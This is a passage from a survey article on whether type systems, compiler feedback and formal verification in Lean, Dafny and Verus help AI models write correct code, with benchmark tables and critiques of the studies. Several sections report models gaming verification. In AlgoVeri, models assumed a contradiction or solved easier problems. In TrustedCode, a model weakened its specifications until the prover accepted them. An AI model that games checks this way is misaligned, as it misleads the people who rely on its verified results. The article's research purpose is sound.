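Huang's team trained two small models this way, one with 220 million parameters and one with 2 billion. They tested them on a subset of Java and on SuFu, a small functional language with its own type system and a public collection of only 290 programs. On SuFu, the larger model solved 43 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, while the same base model trained on ordinary text solved 29 per cent. On Java, it solved 23 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the base model trained on ordinary text. Compilation errors disappeared in SuFu and fell to about 3 per cent in Java.

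The researchers also added the system's parts one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. This table shows the results for the smaller model on SuFu:

| Version | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 10 | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| Ordinary text, rejection sampling | 31% | 33% | – |
| Derivation first, then code | 31% | 36% | 64% |
| Code first, then derivation | 29% | 40% | 57% |
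| TyFlow without checks | 24% | 36% | 74% |
| TyFlow with syntax checks | 28% | 36% | 72% |
| TyFlow with syntax and type checks | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Full TyFlow, with current gap shown | 38% | 47% | 0% |

Training on derivations had little effect by itself. Without checks, TyFlow solved no more tasks at the first attempt than the model trained on ordinary text, and three quarters of its programs still didn't compile. Most of the improvement came from blocking ill-typed choices, which is close to constrained decoding. But derivation training and blocking together did better than discarding bad programs from the ordinary model, so the derivation format may have made the blocking more effective.

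The samples are too small to be sure of TyFlow's advantage. The SuFu percentages imply 58 test tasks, so the difference between 31 and 38 per cent is four tasks. The smaller model's gain on Java, from 10 to 12 per cent, appears to be a single task. TyFlow also had an extra round of training to learn the new format, which could explain part of its advantage.

Huang and colleagues treat rejection sampling as equivalent to constrained decoding, so they didn't test constrained decoding separately. But the two methods can produce very different programs, as the `isNaN` calculation shows, so the comparison doesn't establish that TyFlow is better than a tool like Mündler's.

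### Newer tools

Building a checker for a whole language by hand takes a lot of work, so several newer projects try to make it easier or more general. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets users write rules about a program's structure instead of its characters. On 72 TypeScript problems at five temperatures, 259 of CodeLlama 13B's 360 programs compiled without constraints, 319 with ChopChop and 347 with Mündler's tool, which supports more of the language. Enforcing only ChopChop's grammar reduced the number to 236, probably because the grammar also blocks some valid TypeScript. For these problems, Nagy and colleagues report only whether the programs compiled, not whether they were correct.

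The paper also describes a problem that better coverage wouldn't solve. CodeLlama declared a variable `divisors` with `const`, which means that its value can't change, and several lines later tried to reduce it by one. The type system allows the mistaken declaration and forbids only the later change, and constrained decoding can't go back to correct the declaration. In such cases, the model often filled the rest of the program with blank space, comments or useless calculations.

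*AGDecode* (2026) extends the approach to facts that ordinary types may not capture, such as whether a divisor could be zero. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that its checker allows exactly the texts that can still become valid. The proof covers only syntax, where the prefix language is much easier to compute than for types.

All these tools need control over how the software picks each token. Developers have that control with open-weight models, but commercial services usually return only the chosen tokens. Mündler and colleagues suggest that AI companies could enforce types in their own systems, as some already enforce valid JSON, a common data format.

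### When the model can use the compiler

Part of Mündler's team has since developed a method that works with commercial models. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) checks Rust code while the model is writing it, but sends back an error message instead of blocking tokens. The software copies the unfinished program, closes the open brackets and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. It then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the copy. If there is an error, the model stops, receives the message and starts again, so it can also correct an earlier line.

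In the `parseInt` example, this approach would treat `num` as unfinished and report nothing. After `num, 10`, the first argument would be complete, and the compiler would report the wrong type. The researchers designed the method never to reject a program that could still become valid, so it reports some errors late. It typically reported an error 3 lines after the place the compiler would eventually point to, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only on the finished file. The longest delays mostly involved functions and other names that the model could still have defined later.

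The team tested seven models on translating C code into Rust and on using libraries that had recently changed. It chose these tasks because compilation errors are common in them. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

| Model and task | No feedback | Compiler on finished code | Compiler during generation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, C to Rust | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Average, changed libraries | 28% | 69% | 74% |
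| Claude Opus 4.8, C to Rust | 32% | 61% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 43% | 85% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, C to Rust | 24% | 40% | 54% |
| GLM-5.2, changed libraries | 20% | 53% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, changed libraries | 10% | 48% | 42% |

Running the compiler on finished code raised the average solve rate by about 33 percentage points, and checking during generation added 3 or 4 more. Some models gained much more from the early checks, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained very little, solving one more program out of 60 on the changed libraries. The early checks also saved time, because models no longer finished files that could not compile. Feedback on finished code alone added an average of 233 seconds per task, while combining it with early checks added 135.

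Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues couldn't include constrained decoding in the comparison because they knew of no constrained decoder for Rust. None of the other experiments compares it with a current coding agent that can run a compiler. Constrained decoding could still help small models that run on a developer's own computer, where wasted attempts matter more and the model's token probabilities are available. A strong agent can probably get most of the benefit of enforcing types early from the compiler it already has. The models in the Rust experiment also had no test results to work from. An agent with good tests would find some of the same errors by running them, so early type checks would add even less.

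## Dependent types and programs that carry proofs

The version of `cheapest` that skips the last price is well-typed, so enforcing TypeScript's types, during generation or afterwards, can't stop a model from writing it. A dependent type can refer to particular values, so it can specify which result a function must return. A checker for such types can reject the faulty `cheapest`, but only if somebody has stated precisely what the function should do. Whoever writes a correct version must then prove that it meets that specification.

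### From the length of a list to a sorted permutation

Lean is a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. A Lean programmer can define a list of prices whose type records how many prices it contains:

```lean
inductive Prices : Nat → Type where
  | empty : Prices 0
  | add {n : Nat} (price : Nat) (rest : Prices n) : Prices (n + 1)

def firstPrice {n : Nat} : Prices (n + 1) → Nat
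  | .add price _ => price
```

In this Lean example, a list of three prices has the type `Prices 3`. The function `firstPrice` accepts only lists whose length is `n + 1` for some `n`, so Lean rejects the call `firstPrice Prices.empty`, and the function needs no code for an empty list. With its usual settings, TypeScript accepts `prices[0]` for an empty list, and the result is `undefined`.

Suppose a function joins a list of length `m` to a list of length `n`, and its declared result has length `m + n`. If the first list is empty, the function should return the second one, which has the type `Prices n`. But the declared type is `Prices (0 + n)`. Lean defines addition by counting down the second number, so it can simplify `n + 0` to `n` by calculation, but it can't simplify `0 + n` without a specific value for `n`. The programmer therefore has to cite a proof from Lean's library that `0 + n`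 equals `n` for every `n`.

In this way, type-checking turns into proof-checking. Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of the statement as a value of that type. A function can return a proof along with its ordinary result, as in this first line of a sorting function:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

The function must return a list `ys` together with a proof of the condition after the double slash. The first half requires that no item in `ys` is larger than a later one. The second half requires that `ys` is a permutation of the input `xs`, meaning that it has the same items in some order. No such proof exists for a function that loses an item, so that function doesn't type-check. A correct sorting function doesn't type-check either until its author has found the proof. Lean can check a finished proof mechanically,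 but no procedure finds a proof for every true statement.

A programmer can also give a function an ordinary type and state the requirement as a separate theorem, which is how most of the Lean benchmarks below do it. For `cheapest`, the theorem could be:

```lean
theorem cheapest_correct (prices : List Nat) (h : prices ≠ []) :
    cheapest prices ∈ prices ∧ ∀ p ∈ prices, cheapest prices ≤ p
```

The theorem is that the result is one of the prices and that no price is lower. The version that skips the last price returns 3 for the list [3, 1], so nobody can prove the theorem for that version.

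A full specification raises p in the formula for a checker's gain, p × m × r, because the checker rejects nearly every wrong program. But r may fall, since a repair has to include a proof as well as correct code. The checker also rejects correct programs when the model can't find their proofs, and the formula doesn't include this loss.

### Explicit proofs and automatic solvers

Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, which adds verification to Rust, leave more of the proof to software. In Dafny, the programmer writes what a function needs (`requires`), what it guarantees (`ensures`) and what stays true each time a loop repeats (`invariant`):

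```dafny
method Cheapest(prices: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |prices| > 0
  ensures best in prices
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |prices| ==> best <= prices[k]
{
  best := prices[0];
  for i := 1 to |prices|
    invariant best in prices
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> best <= prices[k]
  {
    if prices[i] < best { best := prices[i]; }
  }
}
```

Dafny turns these annotations into logical conditions. One of them is that if `best` is no higher than any of the first `i` prices, then after another pass through the loop it is no higher than any of the first `i + 1`. Dafny passes the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs. If the loop stopped one price early, the solver couldn't derive the last guarantee, and Dafny would reject the program. Dafny can also reject a correct program if the solver needs an invariant that the programmer hasn't written.

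Dafny's automation makes its results harder to trust. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that a Dafny result depends on a very large solver in which researchers have repeatedly found bugs. Lean checks proofs with a small core program, the kernel, so far less software has to be correct for the result to hold.

### GPT-5 learns some Idris

Idris is another functional language with dependent types, and models' training data contains little of it. Li and Krishnamachari (2026) report in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* that GitHub has 2,275 Idris repositories, compared with more than 24 million for Python. They gave GPT-5 the 56 Idris exercises on Exercism, a website for practising programming, and it solved 22 at the first attempt. It did much better on the exercises that Exercism also offers in other languages, solving 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang.

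Li and Krishnamachari then tried several kinds of help on the exercises GPT-5 had failed:

| Help | Solved, of 56 | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | – |
| Failed tests from Exercism, 1 round | 27 | 4 |
| Failed tests from Exercism, 5 rounds | 27 | 4 |
| Manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 | 7 |
| Idris reference manual | 34 | 11 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 | 31 |

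The jump to 54 is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of compiler errors, because the version with compiler errors had up to 20 rounds and the one with test feedback had at most five. Five rounds of test feedback did no better than one, which suggests that extra rounds alone weren't enough to raise the score. Still, the model often needed more than five rounds with compiler errors. A regression in the paper implies that a 20-line solution took about seven attempts, so a limit of five would probably have lowered the score of 54 considerably.

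Exercism's test feedback may also have included some compiler errors. GPT-5 wrote its manual from the errors in the first round, and these included syntax errors and missing libraries, which a compiler reports.

The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. It gives GPT-5's baseline as 22 solved exercises, but the reported gains and the statement that 33 exercises were left all imply 23. That difference hardly matters next to a gain of 31. The sample prompt is more worrying, because the "template" for the model to complete already contains a full working answer. The researchers may have produced this sample after the experiment, since their script saved GPT-5's answers into the files that had held the starting code. If the real prompts looked like this, the model could have copied some of its answers.

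The experiment also has little to do with dependent types. Of the 355 compiler errors in the first round, only 11 were type mismatches. Another 123 were undefined names, 111 were expressions that Idris could interpret in more than one way, 55 were syntax errors and 15 were missing modules. Most of the exercises also exist in Python and Erlang, which have no dependent types, and the two that the paper prints need only ordinary types. One of these asks for a function that answers a remark with a stock reply, so it takes a string and returns a string. The study is stronger evidence that compiler feedback helps a model with an unfamiliar language than that richer types help it write correct programs.

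### Writing code and proof from a specification

Verified code generation tests the stronger claim. The model gets a formal specification and has to write a program, along with whatever the checker needs to confirm that the program meets the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in English. One of its tasks is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the inputs.

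Each model had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's errors after each attempt. The figures usually quoted are 82 per cent for Dafny, 44 for Verus and 27 for Lean, but these count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single models solved 68 per cent of tasks in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 31 per cent in Verus and 18 per cent in Lean (both GPT-5). Adding an English description of the task did not significantly change the results. The figures date from September 2025 and are useful mainly as a baseline.

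The results from Bursuc and colleagues are also a poor comparison of the three languages, because models translated many of the specifications and sometimes changed what a program had to do. Zhao and colleagues therefore had experts write specifications with the same meaning in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as operations on balanced search trees and shortest paths in a graph. These tasks are harder than most earlier ones because a proof often has to cover a whole data structure, not just one step.

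A second language model judged whether each program that passed the checker actually implemented the requested algorithm. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed the checker, then the percentage that also passed this review.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49 → 43 | 14 → 12 | 23 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 56 → 40 | 26 → 25 | 9 → 8 |
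| gpt-oss-120b, best of 10 runs of 15 rounds | 44 → 29 | 13 → 10 | 26 → 14 |

In some of the rejected programs, the model had cheated, for instance by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others solved an easier problem. For example, a model asked for a fast version of a data structure could write a slow one, because the specification described the results but not the speed.

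Gemini 3 Flash got stuck in different places in the three languages. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds, probably because it had to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, it often cited theorems that don't exist, and it failed to complete proofs even when it had found real theorems.

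These scores were out of date within months. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, tested newer models on the same 77 algorithms in Lean. They ran the models as agents and gave them Lean's tools, a budget of $30 per task and up to three hours. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39 per cent with no special method, and 48 per cent when it had to plan the program and the proof together.

Planning a program and its proof together helps because two programs with the same results can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove correct. To find the largest item in a list, a program can compare the first item with the largest of the rest, and the proof then follows the same steps as the program. A program can also walk along the list and remember the largest item so far. This second program may be shorter, but its proof needs a more general statement about what happens from any starting value, and nothing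 in the specification suggests that statement. An agent that writes the code first may discover the problem only after its proof has failed.

### Whole libraries and existing programs

Li and colleagues also built Lean4Commit0, a benchmark based on 108 open-source libraries in Python, Rust, Java, C and C++. For each library, the agent has to write a few central functions in Lean and prove roughly five theorems about them on average. Some theorems connect several functions. For example, in a task based on Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote machines, a program that stores a setting and then looks it up must get the same value back. If it has stored two values with different priorities, it must get the one with the higher priority.

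The table gives Claude Opus 4.7's solve rates on this benchmark, on AlgoVeri, and on Verina, an older collection of 189 single functions.

| Benchmark, all in Lean | Lean tools only | Program first, then proof | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 68.8% | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri | 39.0% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.2% |

Joint planning did best for all four models on all three benchmarks. But each setting had only one run per task, and on Lean4Commit0 joint planning led the next best method by 24 libraries to 19. Even the best agent left almost four in five libraries unfinished.

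*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks, with 43 repositories containing a total of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. With 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting met 87 per cent of the specifications but fully completed only 27 repositories. At its default setting it completed two, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

The unmet specifications were concentrated in a minority of repositories. A repository has about 63 specifications on average. If GPT-5.5 had met each one independently with a probability of 0.873, the chance of completing an average repository would have been

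0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002,

and it would probably have completed hardly any. Instead it finished most of them, and nine of the 16 unfinished ones had more than ten specifications left. These tended to depend on the same few missing facts about the program as a whole.

Agents that write their own code can sometimes make the proof easier. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. The agent then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to work with the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient.

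The newest results, from November 2026, concern existing code. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) mechanically translated 159 Rust programs into Lean and wrote a specification for each by hand. The agents had up to 100 tool calls per program to prove that it met its specification.

| Agent | All 159 | 93 smaller programs | 66 larger programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
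| GPT-6 Sol | 18.9% | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 17.2% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 0% |

Claude's score rose from 4 to 73 per cent between two versions of Opus. Li and Wang compare their result with older Lean scores, including 3.2 per cent on Verina, but the older models also had to write the code and had far fewer attempts. Agents in the P³ experiments have since reached 77 per cent on Verina.

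Much of the work in Claude's proofs about programs was following the program rather than doing difficult mathematics. Li and Wang compared these proofs with GPT-6 Astra's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. Claude's proofs split into cases more than twice as often, because each branch and loop in the code creates more cases to cover.

Agents also needed to know the library that supports the translated code. A guide to the library, which contained no solutions, helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash prove 34 of the 142 programs it had failed before. Part of that gain may have come from the second attempt itself, since the researchers didn't test a second attempt without the guide.

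Proofs in this benchmark don't cover rounding errors in the original Rust code, and they cover few cases of overflow, a common cause of crashes in the Rust programs that Nogueira's team studied. This is because the translation replaces ordinary decimal numbers with exact ones, and most whole numbers with numbers that can grow without limit.

### Useless programs that meet their specifications

A proof rules out only the failures that the specification forbids. Suppose the author of the sorting function forgets to require a permutation. The function then has to prove only that its result is in order, and Lean accepts this:

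```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) } :=
  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

The program returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list is always in order, so the proof is a single step. Zhao and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in some of their hardest tasks. They removed one part of a specification at a time and checked that the rest would allow a wrong program.

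*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in Dafny. A method should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. Dafny therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

They also tested how often a "verified" program has any specification. They reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool converts to Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99 per cent of the programs. Of these, 95 per cent had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked that they would finish and wouldn't read past the end of a list, but not that they did what the problem asked. On an extended set of tests, 77 per cent of all the programs passed. The example in the prompt had put the requirements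 in test statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification, and Claude copied that pattern.

Requiring a specification doesn't solve the problem if a model writes it. In Vempaty's own system, every part of a program must have a proof that refers to a separate specification, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11 per cent) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (15 per cent) failed on another. Some of these failures may have come from the conversion to Rust or from faulty tests. But on the second benchmark, Vempaty's team also examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the tests. Only 41 per cent of these specifications passed every check, including whether they would reject known wrong outputs. Many of the programs were apparently correct even though their specifications would have accepted incorrect ones.

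A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten Python functions into a verification language, wrote specifications for them and revised the result until an automatic prover accepted it. When a demanding guarantee was too hard to prove, the model fell back on the simplest specification. Ten functions are too few to show how common this is, but the incentive exists whenever success is measured only by whether the prover accepts the result.

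### The audit of CLEVER

People also write wrong specifications, even for benchmarks. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean problems adapted from HumanEval. The model first writes a specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems completed both stages for one problem.

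Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agents on CLEVER, had them explain their failures, and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Another team had earlier tested the specifications automatically with generated examples and flagged only 18 problems.

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in expressing the requirement in Lean, and a common one was to write "and" in place of "if … then". For `cheapest`, the correct form and the faulty form would be:

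```lean
∀ p, p ∈ prices → cheapest prices ≤ p    -- if p is in the list, the result is no higher
∀ p, p ∈ prices ∧ cheapest prices ≤ p    -- every number is in the list
```

No program can satisfy the second line, because no list contains every number. Other specifications were based on a misreading of the English description or left out a requirement. Four problems, including one of the 80, were impossible for other reasons. Two of the four depended on mathematical conjectures that were unproved at the time.

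The faults had made the agents look less capable than they were. The table's second column counts only the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect. In the last column, agents proved their programs against their own specifications, and the count includes only specifications that the agents judged a fair reading of the description.

| Agent | Both stages, by CLEVER's rules | Program proved, sound reference | Program proved, own valid specification |
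|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 of 161 | 70 of 78 | 151 of 157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 of 161 | 72 of 78 | 142 of 157 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35 of 161 | 53 of 78 | 118 of 157 |

The last column is the least certain because CLEVER confirmed the faults in the references but not the validity of the agents' specifications. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output themselves.

Proof attempts did not reliably expose faulty specifications. Agents that tried to prove programs against the reference specifications noticed only about half of the faulty ones. For many of the others, they wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification, especially if the fault made the specification weaker. Comparing the reference with a second, independently written specification exposed far more faults.

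That comparison is also imperfect, because a description in English often leaves something open, such as what a function should do with invalid input, and two people can fill the gap differently without either being wrong. On the 80 problems where the reference was sound, Claude wrote a valid specification for 77 in its first two runs but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. Asking it for several readings of the harder problems raised the number of equivalence proofs to 65.

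CLEVER's test can also accept two specifications that are both nonsense. It asks for a proof of the statement

∀ f, (∀ x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, Q(f, x)),

which says that a program f meets specification P on every input exactly when it meets specification Q on every input. If no program can meet either one, both sides are false for every f and the statement is true, even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

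Newer benchmarks include more checks. In Vero, an agent can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet. Such proofs exposed several mistakes while Ye's team was preparing the benchmark, but they wouldn't expose a specification that is too weak. For Lean4Commit0, Li and colleagues ran the original library and required every result to satisfy the specification. They then changed the library's code so that it behaved differently, and the specifications rejected 98.6 per cent of the altered versions they tried.

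This last check needs a working program to compare with, and it treats any bug in that program as correct behaviour. An agent writing something new has no such program, so a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the intended behaviour.

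## Reports from working codebases and practitioners

Reports from companies can cover the years in which people and agents read, change and add to the code in a working codebase, whereas a benchmark task ends when the tests have run. Like benchmarks built from existing projects, these reports can't easily show what caused a result, and a team that switches models usually changes other things at the same time.

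### One developer, two models and two languages

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer, the paper's first author, for 56 days at the Taiwanese company Pegatron. The developer worked on a production system with a TypeScript front end and a Python back end, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and later 4.8 for the first 28 days. For the next 28, the developer used Opencode, an open-source agent, with compressed versions of the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and 5.2 running on the company's own hardware.

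The study is mainly about cost, but it also compares the two languages by their "fix commit ratio", the share of commits whose message contains "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". Each commit counts towards the main language of the files it changed.

| Model | Fixes in TypeScript | Fixes in Python | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 6.7 points |
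| GLM | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 23.5 points |

The switch to GLM raised the share of fixes by 38 points in Python and 22 in TypeScript. Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's compiler exposed some of GLM's errors while the agent was still working, before they required separate commits to fix. If so, type checking would help weaker models more, which is plausible because they make more type errors.

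The paper describes neither gap as significant on its own. That is clearly right for Opus, whose gap of 6.7 points has a standard error of 8.8. For GLM, the same formula gives a standard error of 5.9, and the gap is four times that. But the formula treats commits as independent, and these weren't. About 70 per cent of the GLM commits fell in runs of three or more fixes, and the longest run had 58. If one underlying fault can produce a string of fixes, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

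A bigger problem is that the Python code had a type checker too. The paper lists mypy among the quality controls on five projects, and the developer's code had to pass strict type checking before it left their machine. So the paper compares a language with a built-in checker to one with an added checker, rather than checked code to unchecked code.

A type checker can also increase the number of fixes. In one of the paper's examples, GLM wrote a call that returned a dictionary for one kind of request and a list for another. Mypy reported an error, and a separate commit added the annotation `dict | list`. Python ignores the annotation when the program runs, so this fix didn't change what the program did.

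Few of the fixes were explicitly about types. Keyword rules classified 20 of GLM's 275 fix commits as syntax and type errors, 29 as misuse of libraries and other interfaces, and 196 as logic errors. Even if all 20 had been in Python, excluding them would lower Python's share of the fixes only from 87 to 86 per cent. However, some type errors may have been counted as logic errors, because that category included every fix that matched no other keyword.

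Like the bug labels in the GitHub study by Ray's team, the measure is weak because it depends on how people word their commit messages. The pattern would even match "prefix". The first author checked every label, but knew what the study was meant to show. Of the fixes made with Opus, 42 per cent repaired tests and the systems that run them, and much of that work was unrelated to errors by the model.

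Front-end and back-end work also differ in ways that could produce more fixes in Python with any model. The switch from Opus to GLM changed the agent software as well as the model. The study is consistent with types helping weaker models more, but these confounds make it weak evidence.

### What TypeScript's growth says about types

In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript as the most-used language on GitHub. It had gained over a million contributors in a year, a rise of 66 per cent, according to GitHub's annual report, Octoverse 2025. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* links this growth to AI and tells developers who use AI that "strongly typed languages are your friend".

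This growth is evidence that types help only if we assume that AI caused it, that AI favoured TypeScript because of its types, and that the developers who chose TypeScript were right about what types would do for them. There is an alternative explanation to consider for each of these assumptions.

GitHub calls the evidence for AI's role "correlative" and also credits frameworks such as Next.js, Angular and Astro, which now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. A developer can therefore be counted as a TypeScript user without having chosen the language.

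Dynamic languages grew quickly as well. Python gained about 850,000 contributors, a rise of 49 per cent, and Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* puts TypeScript's lead over it at only about 42,000. Among projects tagged as AI-related, the picture is even less favourable to types:

| Main language | Typing | AI-tagged projects | Growth in a year |
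|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Dynamic | 582,000 | 51% |
| JavaScript | Dynamic | 88,000 | 25% |
| TypeScript | Typed | 86,000 | 78% |
| Shell | Dynamic | 9,000 | 324% |
| C++ | Typed | 7,800 | 11% |

Shell, the language of command-line scripts, grew fastest, though from a small base, and it has hardly any types. C++, which is statically typed, grew slowest. GitHub attributes the growth of shell scripts to AI taking over the tedious work that had made them painful to write.

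The same explanation could apply to TypeScript. Slashdot's *Is AI Impacting Which Programming Language Projects Use?* quotes GitHub's argument that choosing a powerful but complex language no longer carries a penalty when AI handles the boilerplate. On this account, AI makes types easier to write, whether or not they improve the code.

Growth in a technology's use can also reinforce itself. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) reports that GitHub's Andrea Griffiths calls this a "convenience loop", in which AI makes a technology easy to use, more people use it, and their code becomes training data. A framework's default setting could start such a loop as easily as a type system could. In that case, people would have adopted TypeScript first, and models would have become better at it as a result.

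The TIOBE index, which considers factors such as courses and the number of skilled engineers, also shows no clear trend toward static typing. Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026) covers its October rankings. The languages that gained include both dynamically typed ones (R and Julia) and a statically typed one (Rust), while Go, which is also statically typed, did not gain.

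### Matsakis on Rust

Programming language designers make more specific arguments, which are easier to test. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues that Rust suits coding agents unusually well. Matsakis is one of Rust's lead designers, works at Amazon, and admits a predisposition to this view.

Matsakis argues that a test covers only one case, while type rules apply to the whole program. In his experience, an agent's program often passes the first few tests and then fails the next in a way that is hard to imagine beforehand, because the agent has misunderstood the logic. Rust's rules also cover more than names and kinds of value. For example, a network connection closes automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope, so the agent can't forget to close it. Matsakis adds that types can rule out bugs without establishing that a program is correct.

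Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a stronger claim in January 2026, "if it compiles it's ~correct", which Matsakis quotes and sees some truth in. The results on contest problems contradict this for programs that a model writes from scratch. GPT-4.1-mini's Rust programs passed 67 per cent of test runs and failed to compile in 6 per cent, so those that compiled passed 67 / 94, or 71 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for its Python programs. A Rust program that compiled was therefore hardly more likely to be right than a Python program, even though Rust's compiler is much stricter. The claim is closer to true for small repairs to code that already worked, as in the Shplait experiment, and stronger models may do better on both tasks.

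Szoke (2026), who maintains the Rust tools of the software company Sentry, argues in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding* that the compiler's value lies in the specific feedback it gives a model for its next revision. Szoke therefore objects to judging languages by a model's first attempts. The experiments with compiler feedback on Rust support the claim about feedback for agents that have no tests to run.

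How much the compiler can catch also depends on how the agent uses the types. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *RIIIR*, Matsakis says that agents fail to make the best use of Rust's idioms. One common idiom is to give each unit its own type:

```rust
struct Pounds(u32);
struct Pence(u32);

fn total(price: Pence, express: bool) -> Pence {
    if express { Pence(price.0 + 500) } else { price }
}

fn main() {
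    total(Pounds(20), true);   // error: expected `Pence`, found `Pounds`
}
```

Giving pounds and pence separate types lets the compiler catch code that confuses them. If an agent instead declares both prices as `u32`, a plain whole number, the program still compiles, but the compiler can't catch that mistake. The same compiler can therefore help much more in one codebase than in another written in the same language.

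Matsakis reports that Rust is growing fast, and quotes David Tolnay's figure that Meta's engineers had already written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. But Matsakis also gives two reasons for Rust's popularity that are unrelated to correctness: agents make it easy to try something new, and if every language is equally easy to write, people may as well pick one that runs fast.

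### Ronacher on types that are visible in the text

Ronacher, whose agents did worse with a type checker in the loop in 2025, returned to the subject in February 2026. *A Language For Agents* argues that existing languages made a trade-off that no longer makes sense. Their designers assumed that typing was laborious and let programmers leave out whatever the compiler could infer. These two lines, for example, are interchangeable in TypeScript if the function may find no offer:

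```ts
const offer = cheapestOffer(parcel, "Norway");                      // inferred
const offer: Offer | undefined = cheapestOffer(parcel, "Norway");   // written out
```

The compiler has the same information in both cases. Somebody who reads only the first line can't tell that there may be no offer without looking up the function or starting a language server. Ronacher finds that agents often do neither. They also read code where no language server is running, such as examples in documentation or single files from somebody else's repository. A language should therefore work the same way with and without such tools.

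Much of the essay is about what Ronacher calls local reasoning, the ability to understand a piece of code from the few files an agent has loaded. Static types are only one way to support it. Ronacher praises Go because a name from another package normally carries the package's name, as in `context.Context`, so a plain text search finds where it comes from. This is harder with macros, which generate code that isn't visible in the file, and with aliases, which give one thing several names.

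Ronacher would also like a single command that reports whether the code is acceptable. TypeScript programs can often run despite failing the type check, so an agent gets conflicting signals about whether its program works.

When Ronacher wrote *In Support Of Shitty Types*, he didn't know whether agents did better in TypeScript than in plain JavaScript. In a later essay, he said he often chose TypeScript over Python because the agent "does much better" with it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of types, because TypeScript and Python also differ in other ways. Public benchmarks showed no such advantage for TypeScript on tasks of equal difficulty.

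### Valim on guarantees without static types

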